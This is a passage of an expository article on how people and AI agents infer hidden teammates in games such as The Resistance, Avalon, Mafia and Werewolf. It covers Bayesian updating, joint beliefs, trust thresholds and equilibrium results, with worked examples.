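# How Agents Infer Their Teammates from Behaviour When Identities Are Hidden

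## The problem: working out who is on your side

A hidden-role game privately assigns its players to sides, so not everyone knows who is on which side. Players on the same side are teammates, who win or lose together, and everyone else is their opponent. The best-known examples are party games such as Mafia and The Resistance. Researchers in game theory, cognitive science and artificial intelligence study these games because they isolate a common problem, in which an agent (a person or a program) has to decide whom to trust based mainly on what the others do.

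Five players must carry out a series of tasks. Two of them are saboteurs, and each knows who the other is. The other three want the tasks to succeed, but each knows only their own allegiance. For the first task, the group has to pick two people. If either is a saboteur, the task may fail, and nobody sees who caused the failure. An honest player has two teammates among the four others, so each of the four has an even chance of being one, and six different pairs could be the saboteurs. The player can learn more only from behaviour, by watching who proposes whom, who objects and which tasks fail.

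The saboteurs are the informed side, whose members know which side every player is on. The honest players are the uninformed side, whose members must work out who their teammates are. This is asymmetric information, in which players know different things about the same hidden facts. The informed side is usually the minority, and Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Agenda*, describe the balance as an advantage in numbers for one team and in information for the other.

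*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "role" to mean a player's side together with any extra private information, which may also affect the actions open to the player. Two teammates can therefore have different roles. The paper also gives examples outside recreation. An intruder may control some nodes of a computer network that depends on its nodes cooperating. In federated learning, a central server combines machine-learning models trained by many contributors, some of whom may send doctored input.

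### The formal description

The standard mathematical model is a partially observable stochastic game, which is a stochastic game with private observations. At each step the world is in some state *s*. Every agent chooses an action, the state changes with probabilities that depend on *s* and on all the actions together, and each agent *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. Agent *i* does not see the state, only its own observation *o<sub>i</sub>*. The record of its own actions and observations so far is its history, *h<sub>i</sub>*, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls its private information.

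*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) models hidden roles by adding a role *z*, which is drawn at the start of each game and stays fixed until the end. Each agent knows its own role. An agent's rewards depend on its side. In the two-sided games that Carminati and colleagues analyse, an outcome worth *u* to a member of one side is worth −*u* to a member of the other. If all agents had the same reward, there would be no opponents to identify, though agents could still differ in what they observe.

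A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed. The policy π(*a* | *h*, *z*) gives the probability of action *a* given history *h* and role *z*. Some models replace *h* with only the latest observation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) conditions policies on the whole interaction history, which suits hidden roles better because the evidence about any one player is usually spread over many moves.

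### Side, skill and knowledge

An observer who sees another player's action wants to learn that player's side, which is part of *z*. The other two unknowns in π(*a* | *h*, *z*) are *h*, what the actor knew at the time, and π itself, which covers the actor's skill and preferred style of play. The observer can easily mistake any of these unknowns for another.

Suppose a player votes for a team that turns out to include a saboteur. The other players can't tell from that vote alone whether she is the other saboteur. She may be an honest player who votes carelessly, or who likes to approve early teams to see what happens. She may also be careful and honest but have had no way of knowing that the team included a saboteur.

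*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that partly separates agents' allegiances from their skill. Its hypotheses specify who is cooperating with whom and how many steps ahead of the others each agent reasons, while a separate number, β, sets how reliably agents pick their best action. The observer expects perfect choices when β is very large, so one odd move can be enough to show who is on which side, but expects random choices when β is close to zero and so learns almost nothing about sides from any move. An observer who misjudges skill will therefore infer too much or too little from the same behaviour.

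*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) defines theory of mind as the ability to understand that others can have differing knowledge and goals. In hidden-role games, what a player knows can help reveal which side they are on. The rulebook of *The Resistance* advises honest players to watch who approves a team, since the saboteurs know each other and may vote yes just because one of them is on it.

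In ad hoc teamwork, an agent cooperates with unfamiliar partners without prior coordination. It often has to work out only how skilled they are and what they know, because they all want the same result. In a hidden-role game, a skilled and well-informed partner may also be working for the other side.

### Why three players differ from two

An agent has to decide whether to cooperate or compete when there are two players, and with whom to cooperate when there are three or more. Shum and colleagues note that agents in these larger groups can also cooperate in order to compete, as when two join forces against a third.

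This undermines a guarantee that much research on game-playing programs relied on. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that secures a certain result whatever the opponent does, and can follow it without forming any opinion of the opponent. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) shows how a third player changes this. In its game Matching, three players each choose one of two actions, and a player who chooses differently from both others loses outright. If one player always repeats the same action, the other two do best by both choosing the opposite, for a payoff of ½ each. Standard learning programs instead drifted, from almost every starting point, towards copying the repeated action, for ⅓ each. Neither could gain by switching alone. Of 1,000 randomly drawn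 three-player games, 54% contained an alliance dilemma, a situation in which a pair would gain by cooperating but each member has a reason to defect.

In Matching, everybody can see who the possible allies are, and the difficulty is getting them to trust one another. Team sports and most team video games remove this difficulty by announcing the teams. Hidden-role games fall in between, because the sides are fixed from the start but the players have to discover them.

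Carminati and colleagues give an example with three players, whose cards assign two of them to the majority and one to the minority. After some discussion they vote to elect one of the three, and the elected player's side wins. If nobody gets a majority of the votes, the minority wins. The two majority players have enough votes to decide the election, yet they can win at most two thirds of the time, because the minority player can talk exactly as a majority player would. The discussion then gives them no information, and they can do no better than elect someone at random.

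### The Resistance and Avalon

The Resistance is a card game for five to ten players. The five-player version is the case described in the opening, with three members of the Resistance against two Spies. The Spies learn who their partner is while the others have their eyes closed. The game then lasts up to five missions, which need teams of two, three, two, three and three players.

For each mission, a leader proposes a team. All five players vote on it in secret and then reveal their votes at the same time, so everyone can see who approved. If a majority does not approve, the next player becomes leader and proposes again. Five rejections in a row lose the game for the Resistance. Once a team is approved, each member plays a card face down. Members of the Resistance must play Success, while Spies may play Success or Fail. Someone shuffles the cards before revealing them, and a single Fail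 makes the mission fail. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, and the Spies win after three failed ones. Players may say anything, true or false, but may not show their character cards.

Avalon is a variant of The Resistance with special roles. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) uses the version in which one Resistance member is Merlin, who knows who the Spies are, and one Spy is the Assassin. If the Resistance completes three missions, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and the Spies win if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to steer the group without appearing to know anything. The role also shows why a player's knowledge and side need to be treated separately, since a player who is suspiciously good at avoiding Spies is well informed and may for that reason be on the Resistance.

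An ordinary Resistance member starts a five-player game knowing only her own role and that two of the other four players are Spies. If she goes on a two-person mission with a random partner, the chance that the team is free of Spies is one in two. On a three-person mission with two random partners, it is one in six. This is lower than the one in four given by multiplying the two even chances, because she has only two teammates and finding one makes the next less likely. An agent choosing a team therefore needs more than a confidence level, the probability it assigns to one other agent being its teammate. It needs a joint belief, which gives a probability for every complete assignment of roles to players. Five-player Avalon with Merlin and the Assassin has 60 such assignments.

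Some players learn more than others from a failed mission. If a two-person team fails, a Resistance member on the team knows that the other member is a Spy. A Resistance member who stayed behind learns only that at least one of the two team members is a Spy, which leaves five of the original six pairs. A successful mission rules out nothing, since a Spy may play Success to gain trust.

### Mafia and Werewolf

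Dimitry Davidoff invented Mafia in 1986 while studying psychology in Moscow. Andrew Plotkin later gave it the werewolf theme, and the rules in Plotkin's *A Mind Game* are typical of how people now play. Two players are werewolves, one is the seer, the rest are ordinary villagers, and a moderator runs the game. At night the werewolves silently agree on a victim, and the seer points at one player and learns from the moderator whether that player is a werewolf. In the morning everyone learns who died and sees the victim's role card. During the day the survivors argue until a majority votes to kill someone, and then they see that player's card too. The villagers, including the seer, win by killing both werewolves. The werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers.

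The rules vary between versions of the game, and some of the differences affect how much evidence players have. Davidoff's original game had no seer, and players who were voted out did not reveal their roles. The mathematical version in *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) can have several detectives, who do the seer's job, and the mafia must eliminate every citizen to win. The nine-player game in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) has three werewolves, a seer, a witch, a hunter and three villagers.

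*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) groups social deduction games by how hidden information becomes public. In Werewolf it emerges through accusations, votes and deaths, and in Avalon through a formal procedure of proposals and missions.

| | The Resistance and Avalon | Mafia and Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Proposed teams, every player's vote, the number of Fail cards | Accusations, daytime votes, who died and (in most versions) the dead player's card |
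| Hidden | Who played which mission card; every player's side and role | Who is a werewolf among the living; whom the seer checked and the result |
| Who starts with more knowledge | The Spies, and in Avalon also Merlin | The werewolves; the seer gains knowledge each night |

### Two kinds of error

An agent can mistake an opponent for a teammate (a false positive) or a teammate for an opponent (a false negative). Davidoff designed Mafia with these errors in mind, and wrote in 2005 that "to force players in accepting errors was one of my primary concerns".

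The two errors do different amounts of harm, and the harm changes as a game goes on. In The Resistance, trusting a Spy on the first mission may cause one of the three failures that lose the game, but that failure gives the group some evidence to reason from. After two failures, the same mistake can end the game. Rejecting a sound team does little harm on the first proposal of a round but loses the game on the fifth. With five players, a three-person team has no Spies only if it consists of the entire Resistance, so a leader who wrongly suspects even one teammate cannot propose it without including someone they suspect. The Resistance must win at least one mission with a team this large, because it needs three successes and only two of the five missions take two players.

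False negatives, where players mistake a villager for a werewolf, do more harm in Werewolf. In a game with eight players, two of them werewolves, the first night leaves five villagers. If the group kills a villager the next day, four remain, and the second night leaves three. A second mistake leaves two villagers against two werewolves, and the werewolves win. The group can't avoid this risk by refusing to choose, because each day ends with a killing.

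An agent therefore cannot decide whether to cooperate from its confidence level alone. The trust threshold, the confidence level above which cooperating has the higher expected payoff, depends on how much harm each error would do at that moment. Han, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Classifying Ambiguous Identities in Hidden-Role Stochastic Games with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly gave their card-playing agent separate estimates of how likely another player is to be a teammate and how risky a false positive would be.

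### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can establish what an agent ought to believe after a given history, and how often a side can win against opponents who play as well as possible. These results are exact under their assumptions, but they do not show whether any actual agent reasons that way. Researchers can partly test this by giving people and a model the same few moves and comparing their judgements of who is working with whom. Close agreement suggests that the model captures how people infer alliances, though both could be wrong, especially about players who are trying to mislead them.

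Tournaments between programs show which methods of recognising a partner do well against a particular set of entrants, but a different set might produce a different winner.

In simulations with trained agents, the experimenters know every role and can check an agent's beliefs against the truth over thousands of games. They can also remove one component to see what it contributed. The main weakness is the narrow range of partners. In self-play, an agent trains by playing against copies of itself, so it never meets a partner that learned differently. Chance also affects the results. When Kopparapu and colleagues ran the same training ten times, the uninformed side came to dominate in five runs and the informed side in the other five.

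Live play with people is a better test of whether a policy works among strangers, but a win rate reflects everything an agent does well or badly, not only the quality of its beliefs. Experiments with language models add open conversation, which many earlier agents did without, and researchers can measure how well a model reads other players separately from how well it influences them. This separation is useful because Zhang and colleagues found that training models only on wins and losses did not reliably improve their play, whereas rewarding them for identifying hidden roles did make them better at it.

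## Theory: from observed actions to a decision to trust

Game theorists treat a hidden role as a case of incomplete information, in which players are unsure of basic facts about the game they are in. Harsanyi (1967) developed the theory of such games in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*. Players may be uncertain about payoffs, the strategies open to others or what others know, and each has a subjective probability distribution over the possibilities. For most of the paper, Harsanyi assumes that these distributions are consistent, meaning that each player's distribution comes from conditioning the same basic distribution on that player's private information.

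Dealing the role cards in The Resistance creates a basic distribution of this kind. All ten possible pairs of Spies are equally likely at first. After looking at her own card, a Resistance member still has six pairs to consider, while a Spy knows the right one. Their beliefs differ only because they have seen different things. Once play begins, their beliefs stay consistent only if they also agree on how each role tends to behave, and real players often disagree about that.

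### Updating on a failed mission

Let ρ stand for a complete assignment of roles to players, and *x* for something the observer has just seen. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each assignment:

P(ρ | *x*) = P(ρ) × P(*x* | ρ) / Σ<sub>ρ′</sub> P(ρ′) × P(*x* | ρ′)

P(ρ) is the prior, the probability of the assignment before the observation. P(*x* | ρ) is the likelihood, which is how probable the observation would be if the players held those roles. The denominator adds up prior times likelihood over every possible assignment, so that the new probabilities sum to one. These probabilities then serve as the prior for the next observation, so an observer can work through a whole game one action at a time.

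Suppose a Resistance member stays behind with C and D while A and B go on the first mission, and one Fail card comes up. The figures in this and later examples about The Resistance are original calculations from assumed sabotage rates, and none comes from a published study.

The observer can't see who played the Fail card, so the likelihood of an assignment is the total probability of all the ways its two Spies could have produced exactly one Fail. Let each Spy on a mission play Fail with probability *q*, independently of the other. If only one of A and B is a Spy, the likelihood is *q*. If both are Spies, either one could have played the Fail while the other played Success, so the likelihood is 2*q*(1 − *q*). If the Spies are C and D, the likelihood is 0 because neither was on the mission.

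| Spies | Prior | Likelihood if *q* = 0.8 | New probability if *q* = 0.8 | New probability if *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.091 | 0 |
| A and C | 1/6 | 0.80 | 0.227 | 0.25 |
| A and D | 1/6 | 0.80 | 0.227 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 1/6 | 0.80 | 0.227 | 0.25 |
| B and D | 1/6 | 0.80 | 0.227 | 0.25 |
| C and D | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *q* = 0.8, the rows that contain A sum to a probability of 0.545 that A is a Spy, and the rows that contain C sum to 0.455 for C. The failed mission has barely moved either probability from 0.5.

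In general, the probability that A is a Spy is (2 − *q*)/(3 − *q*), which falls as *q* rises. The more likely Spies are to sabotage, the more likely two of them would have been to produce two Fail cards, so a single Fail card is evidence against A and B both being Spies. If Spies always sabotage, A and B cannot both be Spies, and each player's probability of being a Spy returns to exactly 0.5.

Now suppose that a lone Spy on the team always plays Fail, but that when both Spies are on the team, by convention only one of them does. The likelihood is then 1 for each of the five remaining pairs, and the probability that A is a Spy rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the observer has seen the same card and a lone Spy behaves as before. The observer therefore can't calculate this probability without assuming something about how Spies play.

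### Why separate confidence levels are not enough

When Spies always sabotage independently, an observer learns from the mission that exactly one of A and B is a Spy, and exactly one of C and D. Her joint belief contains this connection, so if B later turns out to be a Resistance member, she knows A must be a Spy. If she kept only a separate confidence level for each player, she would lose the connection and conclude that the mission had taught her nothing, since all four players would still be at 0.5, where they began.

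Leaving it out leads to bad teams. The observer needs two companions for the second mission. With *q* = 0.8, these are the chances that both are teammates:

| Companions | Multiplying the separate confidence levels | Using the joint belief |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.207 | 0 |
| One of A and B, one of C and D | 0.248 | 0.227 |
| C and D | 0.298 | 0.091 |

An observer who multiplies her separate confidence levels for each player will choose C and D, because each looks a little less suspicious than A or B. But C and D can both be teammates only if A and B are both Spies, which is unlikely given the single Fail card. She would do better to choose one player from each pair.

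Programs can make a similar mistake even when they track whole assignments of roles to players. Serrino and colleagues had their Avalon agent delete any assignment that contradicted the public record.

### What the other players know

In the mission example, the likelihoods depended only on the players' roles. Votes are harder to interpret because a sensible vote also depends on what the voter knows. If B is a Resistance member, B knows after the failed mission that A is a Spy and should reject any later team that includes A.

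Suppose B approves one. If a Resistance member in B's position would do this one time in twenty and a Spy half the time, a Spy is ten times as likely to cast this vote. The probability that B is a Spy therefore rises from 0.545 to 0.923. An observer who forgot what B must know, and assumed that a Resistance member would also approve half the time, would learn nothing from the vote.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, built this reasoning into a general model, the interactive POMDP. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes a single agent that acts on its beliefs about a world it observes imperfectly. Other agents appear only as noise in the environment, so the agent cannot learn anything about them. In the interactive version, agent *i* has beliefs about pairs (*s*, *m<sub>j</sub>*), where *s*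 is the physical state of the world and *m<sub>j</sub>* is a model of agent *j*. The model can simply assume that *j* chooses every action with equal probability, or it can attribute beliefs, preferences and rational choice to *j*. In a hidden-role game, *m<sub>j</sub>* would include both *j*'s side and what *j* has seen.

After each step, agent *i* works out what each model of *j* would have done and assigns more probability to the states and models that fit what *i* observed. It must then consider what *j* probably observed and how that changed *j*'s beliefs.

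Since *j* may be modelling *i* in turn, this reasoning could go on forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop it at a fixed depth. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, a level-1 agent models level-0 agents, and so on. If an agent considers *M* models at each level, reasoning to level *l* takes about as much computation as solving *M<sup>l</sup>* ordinary POMDPs. An agent with a fixed depth may also fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. This is a serious weakness in hidden-role games, because a Spy who knows which votes look suspicious can avoid casting them.

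### The trust threshold

The observer still has to turn her belief into a choice. Let *c* be her confidence level in the other player. Let *G* be what she gains by cooperating with a teammate instead of refusing, and *L* what she loses by cooperating with an opponent instead of refusing. Cooperation changes her expected payoff by

*cG* − (1 − *c*)*L*

This is positive when *cG* is greater than (1 − *c*)*L*, which rearranges to

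*c* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, which depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*. *G* is the gain missed through a false negative, and *L* is the loss from a false positive. The threshold is 0.5 when the two are equal, 0.75 when *L* is three times *G*, and 0.9 when *L* is nine times *G*.

Suppose the observer goes on a two-person mission with a partner, and it succeeds. Her confidence in the partner was 0.5 beforehand. A teammate always plays Success, while a Spy with *q* = 0.8 does so with probability 0.2. Her new confidence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.833. That is high enough to trust the partner again if *L* = 3*G*, but not if *L* = 9*G*. For a team of three, she has to calculate *c* from her joint belief.

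The formula requires the agent to know *G* and *L*, which is often difficult in the middle of a game. Han and colleagues' card-playing agent instead compares its confidence level with a learned estimate of risk.

Political scientists use the same rule to study distrust between states. In a security dilemma, two states both prefer peace, but each may turn aggressive out of fear of the other. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examined how such states can reassure each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse the basic one-round game behind this work. Each player is either normal or bad, and bad players are always aggressive. A normal player receives 1 if both players are peaceful, 0 if both are aggressive, *g* < 1 if only it is aggressive, and −*l* if only its opponent is. If normal opponents are peaceful, a normal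 player should be peaceful when the probability that its opponent is normal is at least *l*/(*l* + 1 − *g*). This is the trust threshold again, with *L* = *l* and *G* = 1 − *g*.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that trust has to be mutual. Even if everyone knows that player 1 is normal, peace is impossible when player 1 has too little confidence in player 2, because player 2 expects aggression and responds in kind. Suspicion can similarly stop teammates in a hidden-role game from helping each other. Suppose the observer is 0.833 confident that her partner is a teammate, but a real teammate would return her cooperation only 85% of the time, and being let down by a teammate is as harmful as being betrayed by an opponent. The probability that her cooperation is returned is then 0.708, which is below the threshold of 0.75.

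### When behaviour carries no information

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a player is a teammate after an action equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that action from a teammate divided by its probability from an opponent. If teammates and opponents are equally likely to take an action, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many times the observer sees it. For example, if Spies always play Success on the first mission, a successful first mission leaves the probability that the partner is a teammate at 0.5. For this reason, an informed side that plays well will often imitate the other side.

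Honest players can also destroy information. If everyone approves the first team out of habit, nobody learns anything from those votes.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a more damaging case, in a repeated version of their game where a peaceful move sometimes looks aggressive to the other side. If both players can tell when this has happened, two normal players eventually recognise each other and settle into peace. If only the player who misread the move knows what they saw, the pair can get stuck in permanent conflict. Each normal player then behaves as a bad one would, so neither can learn that the other is normal. In the model, players care only about the current round, so nobody will risk a peaceful move just to see how the other responds.

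Watching the same agent in different groups can help reveal its motives. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate others. In their model, an agent's reward is its own private reward plus λ times the average of the others' private rewards. A positive λ makes the agent altruistic and a negative one makes it hostile. They prove that an observer who watches only one group generally can't work out the agents' private rewards, even if she knows every agent's λ. Watching the agents in several groups can remove almost all of this ambiguity, provided the groups lead to sufficiently different situations.

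Players of The Resistance can use the same idea. After A and B fail a mission together, the observer could go on a two-person mission with A, where any Fail card must be A's. However, the proof does not apply directly, because Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent's λ stays the same whoever its partners are, while a Spy wants to help the other Spy and harm everyone else.

### Paying for an informative action

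The trust threshold is set as if each decision were the last. When more decisions will follow, it can be worth accepting a loss now to learn something.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduce their model with the tiger game, a standard illustration. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. The threshold formula gives the same figure, because opening the right door is 11 better than listening and opening the wrong one is 99 worse.

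An agent that starts with 50% confidence about which door is safe and must open one at once has an expected loss of 45. One growl raises its confidence to 85%, which is still too low to justify opening a door, but two growls from the same side raise it to 97%. Suppose the agent has three moves and plans to listen twice, then open a door if the growls agree or listen again if they don't. This plan has an expected payoff of about 2.7 after deducting the penalties for listening.

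A Spy can choose what to reveal, unlike a tiger that growls whether or not anyone is listening. Suppose an observer believes with probability 0.5 that her partner is a teammate. On an upcoming important task, cooperating with a teammate gains 1 and cooperating with an opponent loses 3. Her confidence is below the threshold of 0.75, so she would refuse and get nothing. She could first try a smaller task, with the gain and the loss both multiplied by α. Assume that a Spy sabotages the smaller task with probability 0.8 and always sabotages the important one.

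The trial succeeds with probability 0.6 and fails with probability 0.4, so its expected result is 0.6α − 1.2α, or −0.6α. But if it succeeds, her confidence rises to 0.833 and the important task has an expected value of 0.333. That adds 0.6 × 0.333, or 0.2. The trial is therefore worth running whenever α is below one third.

The trial can also be too small. If very little is at stake, a Spy will prefer to behave well and wait to sabotage the important task. Once the Spy's chance of sabotaging the trial drops below two thirds, a success no longer raises the probability that the partner is not a Spy above 0.75, so it doesn't change the observer's decision.

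Kydd's central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested a two-round version of Kydd's model in which the first-round payoffs are α times those of the second. A benign player prefers to return cooperation, while a hostile one prefers to exploit it. When initial trust is low, the model predicts that hostile players will sometimes cooperate in a first round with small stakes, hoping to exploit their partner later. If the stakes are very large, even benign players will be afraid to cooperate. In an intermediate range of stakes, only benign players cooperate, so cooperation identifies them. Kydd shows that this range exists however low the initial trust is, though it shrinks as trust falls.

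The experiment had 321 participants, almost all undergraduates. In each game the computer paired two people at random and told each of them their own type and the probability that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round. After the first round, each participant guessed the other's type and stated how sure they were, then played the second round.

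Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes, but nearly 85% at the highest. Accordingly, participants' trust rose more after a partner cooperated at higher stakes. As Kydd's model predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate. Even then, they did so only a little over 40% of the time, so the mechanism worked much more weakly than the theory predicts.

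### Wrong models and poorly calibrated confidence

An observer who applies Bayes' rule correctly can still misjudge a teammate if her assumptions about behaviour are mistaken. Suppose she believes that Spies sabotage a first mission 80% of the time, but these Spies do so only 30% of the time. After a successful two-person mission, she assigns a probability of 0.833 to her partner being loyal, when the correct figure is 0.588. If *L* = 3*G*, she will trust the partner and lose about 0.65*G* on average.

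Honest mistakes also cause trouble. In the security dilemma, if the observer suspects another player with probability 0.2, and normal players' peaceful moves look aggressive 10% of the time, one aggressive-looking move raises her suspicion to 0.71. If she assumes that such moves never happen by accident, her suspicion rises to 1. Bayes' rule can't lower it afterwards, because the probability that the player is normal is now zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. Leaving some probability for errors is safer, except where the rules of the game make an assignment impossible.

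An agent's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Of all the players to whom the agent assigns 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be teammates. An agent can tell teammates and opponents apart without being well calibrated. If it gave every teammate 0.7 and every opponent 0.6, it would rank them perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.75 for cooperating, it would never cooperate with anyone.

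Observers can become overconfident by counting related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Suppose 20% of Spies are patient and always play Success on their first two missions, while the rest always play Fail. A partner who has played Success once is a teammate with probability 0.833. A second Success adds no evidence, because any Spy who played Success on the first mission is patient and will do so again on the second. An observer who thinks each Spy chooses independently on each mission would raise the probability to 0.962, which would take her past the 0.9 threshold and lead her to make a bad decision.

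Participants in Yoder and Haynes's experiment tended to make the opposite mistake. Benign players had a trust threshold of 0.5 in the second round, because cooperating with a cooperative partner earned them 33 cents more than defecting, and cooperating with a defector cost them about the same. Yet they defected in the first round 43.4% of the time when cooperating would have earned them more, even given how the other participants actually behaved. When the chance of a benign partner was two thirds and the first-round stakes were 0.6 times those of the second, cooperating in the first round earned an expected $0.91 and defecting $0.65.

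Yoder and Haynes then compared the beliefs of benign players who cooperated and benign players who defected, in conditions where cooperation was the better choice. After seeing their partner cooperate, the cooperators raised their trust by an average of 0.254 and the defectors by 0.189. The cooperators guessed their partner's type correctly 79% of the time, against 65% for the defectors. This suggests that many defectors were too pessimistic about their partners, although some may have disliked taking risks.

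## Theory: what can be inferred when the hidden side plays its best

So far, the observer has drawn her conclusions from an assumption about how Spies behave, such as an 80% chance of sabotage. Spies who know her assumption can mislead her by behaving differently. Game theorists therefore ask how often the uninformed side can win if its informed opponents know its strategy and respond in the most damaging way. In Mafia, a simple game for which this question has an exact answer, the informed side's best response is to behave just like everyone else.

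### Mafia without a detective

Braverman and colleagues found the best strategies for a version of Mafia that has no detective. The citizens' strategy ignores behaviour. Every morning each surviving player announces a whole number, all at the same moment. They add up the numbers and divide by the number of survivors, and the remainder picks out one player, whom every citizen votes to eliminate. If even one citizen chooses a number at random, the remainder is random, whatever the mafia announces. The mafia can't outvote the citizens while the citizens are in the majority. The announcements have to be simultaneous because a mafia member who spoke last could choose a number that pointed to a citizen.

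No strategy works better for the citizens than eliminating players at random if the mafia plays its best reply. The mafia can copy whatever the citizens do, and if all the players behave alike, the voters pick mafia members no more often than a random draw would.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, calculated how often the mafia wins under random elimination. Let *w*(*n*, *m*) be its chance of winning when *n* players are alive in the morning and *m* of them are mafia. Then

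*w*(*n*, *m*) = ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) × *w*(*n* − 2, *m*) + (*m*/*n*) × *w*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1)

The first term is for a vote that eliminates a citizen, and the second is for a vote that eliminates a mafia member. In both cases the mafia kills a citizen that night, so the game loses two players. The mafia's chance of winning is 0 once it has no members left and 1 once it outnumbers the citizens. In the eight-player game of Werewolf described earlier, the first night leaves five villagers and two werewolves. Without a seer, the formula gives the werewolves a 27/35 chance of winning, or about 77%.

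Extra citizens do not always help their side. A single mafia member among four players wins with probability 0.375, but this rises to 0.406 if five more citizens join. With four players, the last vote is a random choice between two survivors. With nine, it is among three, so the mafia member is more likely to survive it.

A small mafia can compete with a large town. Each day and night together remove two players, but mafia members are at risk only during the day, so in percentage terms the mafia shrinks half as fast as the whole group. If a game of 10,000 players starts with 100 mafia members, on average about 10 of them are still alive when 100 players remain, so their share has grown from 1% to 10%. Braverman and colleagues proved that the two sides have comparable chances when the mafia numbers on the order of √*R*, where *R* is the initial number of players. In their simulations, the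 odds were even at about 0.643√*R* mafia members.

*Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) refines this figure using Migdał's exact solution. For an even number of players, the winning chance of a mafia with *x*√*R* members approaches 2Φ(*x*) − 1 as *R* grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mafia therefore has an even chance of winning when it has 0.6745√*R* members in a very large town, or about 0.65√*R* in groups of up to 100. Three mafia members among 16 players win 57.6% of the time, seven among 100 win 53.0%, and 100 among 10,000 win about 68%.

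Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, mistakenly objected that Braverman and colleagues' theorem does not establish the square-root result. Yao's counterexample uses bounds that change with the size of the town, but the theorem requires bounds that depend only on the ratio of the mafia's size to √*R*. Braverman and colleagues also conjectured that a mafia that acts more often needs fewer members for even odds, for example only about the cube root of *R* with two nights for every day.

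The random draw protects the villagers only while they are in the majority. *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) considers a game with two werewolves and two villagers left, where a tied vote is broken by eliminating one of the tied players at random. If the draw picks a werewolf, both werewolves can vote for the same villager instead and force a tie. This raises their chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8. It also exposes them both, but by then the villagers have too few votes to use the information.

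### What one detective changes

Braverman and colleagues then added a detective, equivalent to the seer in Werewolf. With a single detective, the mafia must make up a fixed share of the town to have a comparable chance of winning, rather than a number of the order of √*R*. Their proof covers mafias that make up less than 1/49 of the players.

A detective helps the town more by collecting the names of citizens than by exposing mafia members. Exposing them is not enough because he can expect to live long enough to investigate only about half of the mafia, and if the mafia is large, the remaining half is still far more than √*R*. Instead, he investigates players at random for a set number of nights while everyone else votes at random. He then sends an encrypted list of the living citizens he has found to everyone on it, and asks the town to vote him out. When he dies, the town sees his role,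 which proves to those who received the list that it is genuine.

The listed citizens now know one another, just as the mafia members do. Each day, the highest-ranked survivor on the list picks a player who is not on it and privately tells the other listed citizens. They all vote for that player in an anonymous ballot while the unlisted citizens abstain, and the whole town then eliminates whoever got the most votes. This works as long as the listed citizens outnumber the mafia, even if they do not know who any of the mafia members are.

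The strategy relies on private messages. Without them, the detective has to wait until he has identified more than half of the survivors as citizens, then publish the list and have the town eliminate him. The people on the list can then vote out everyone else. A detective seldom lives that long, and the proof guarantees only a 1 in 108 chance that he will, even when the mafia makes up less than 1/72 of the players. Wang also points out that the original strategy does not suit ordinary games, in which players talk only in public and may never learn the side of someone they voted out.

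### Splitting each player in two

Carminati and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to hidden-role games in general. They replace each player with two. Player B becomes B⁺, who acts for B if the cards put B on the uninformed side, and B⁻, who acts for B if the cards put B on the informed side. The other players see what B does and says, but not which of the two is acting.

In this split-personality game, all the plus players are on one side and all the minus players are on the other. No sides are hidden, so researchers can analyse it with the existing theory of team games. The original uncertainty becomes uncertainty about who is controlling each player. In a second version, one adversary controls all the minus players, which suits a computer network where a single intruder has taken over several machines.

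A hidden-role equilibrium is the best joint strategy for the plus players, judged by how well it does against the minus players' best reply. If *x* is the joint strategy of the plus players, *y* that of the minus players and *u* the expected payoff to the uninformed side, the value of the game is

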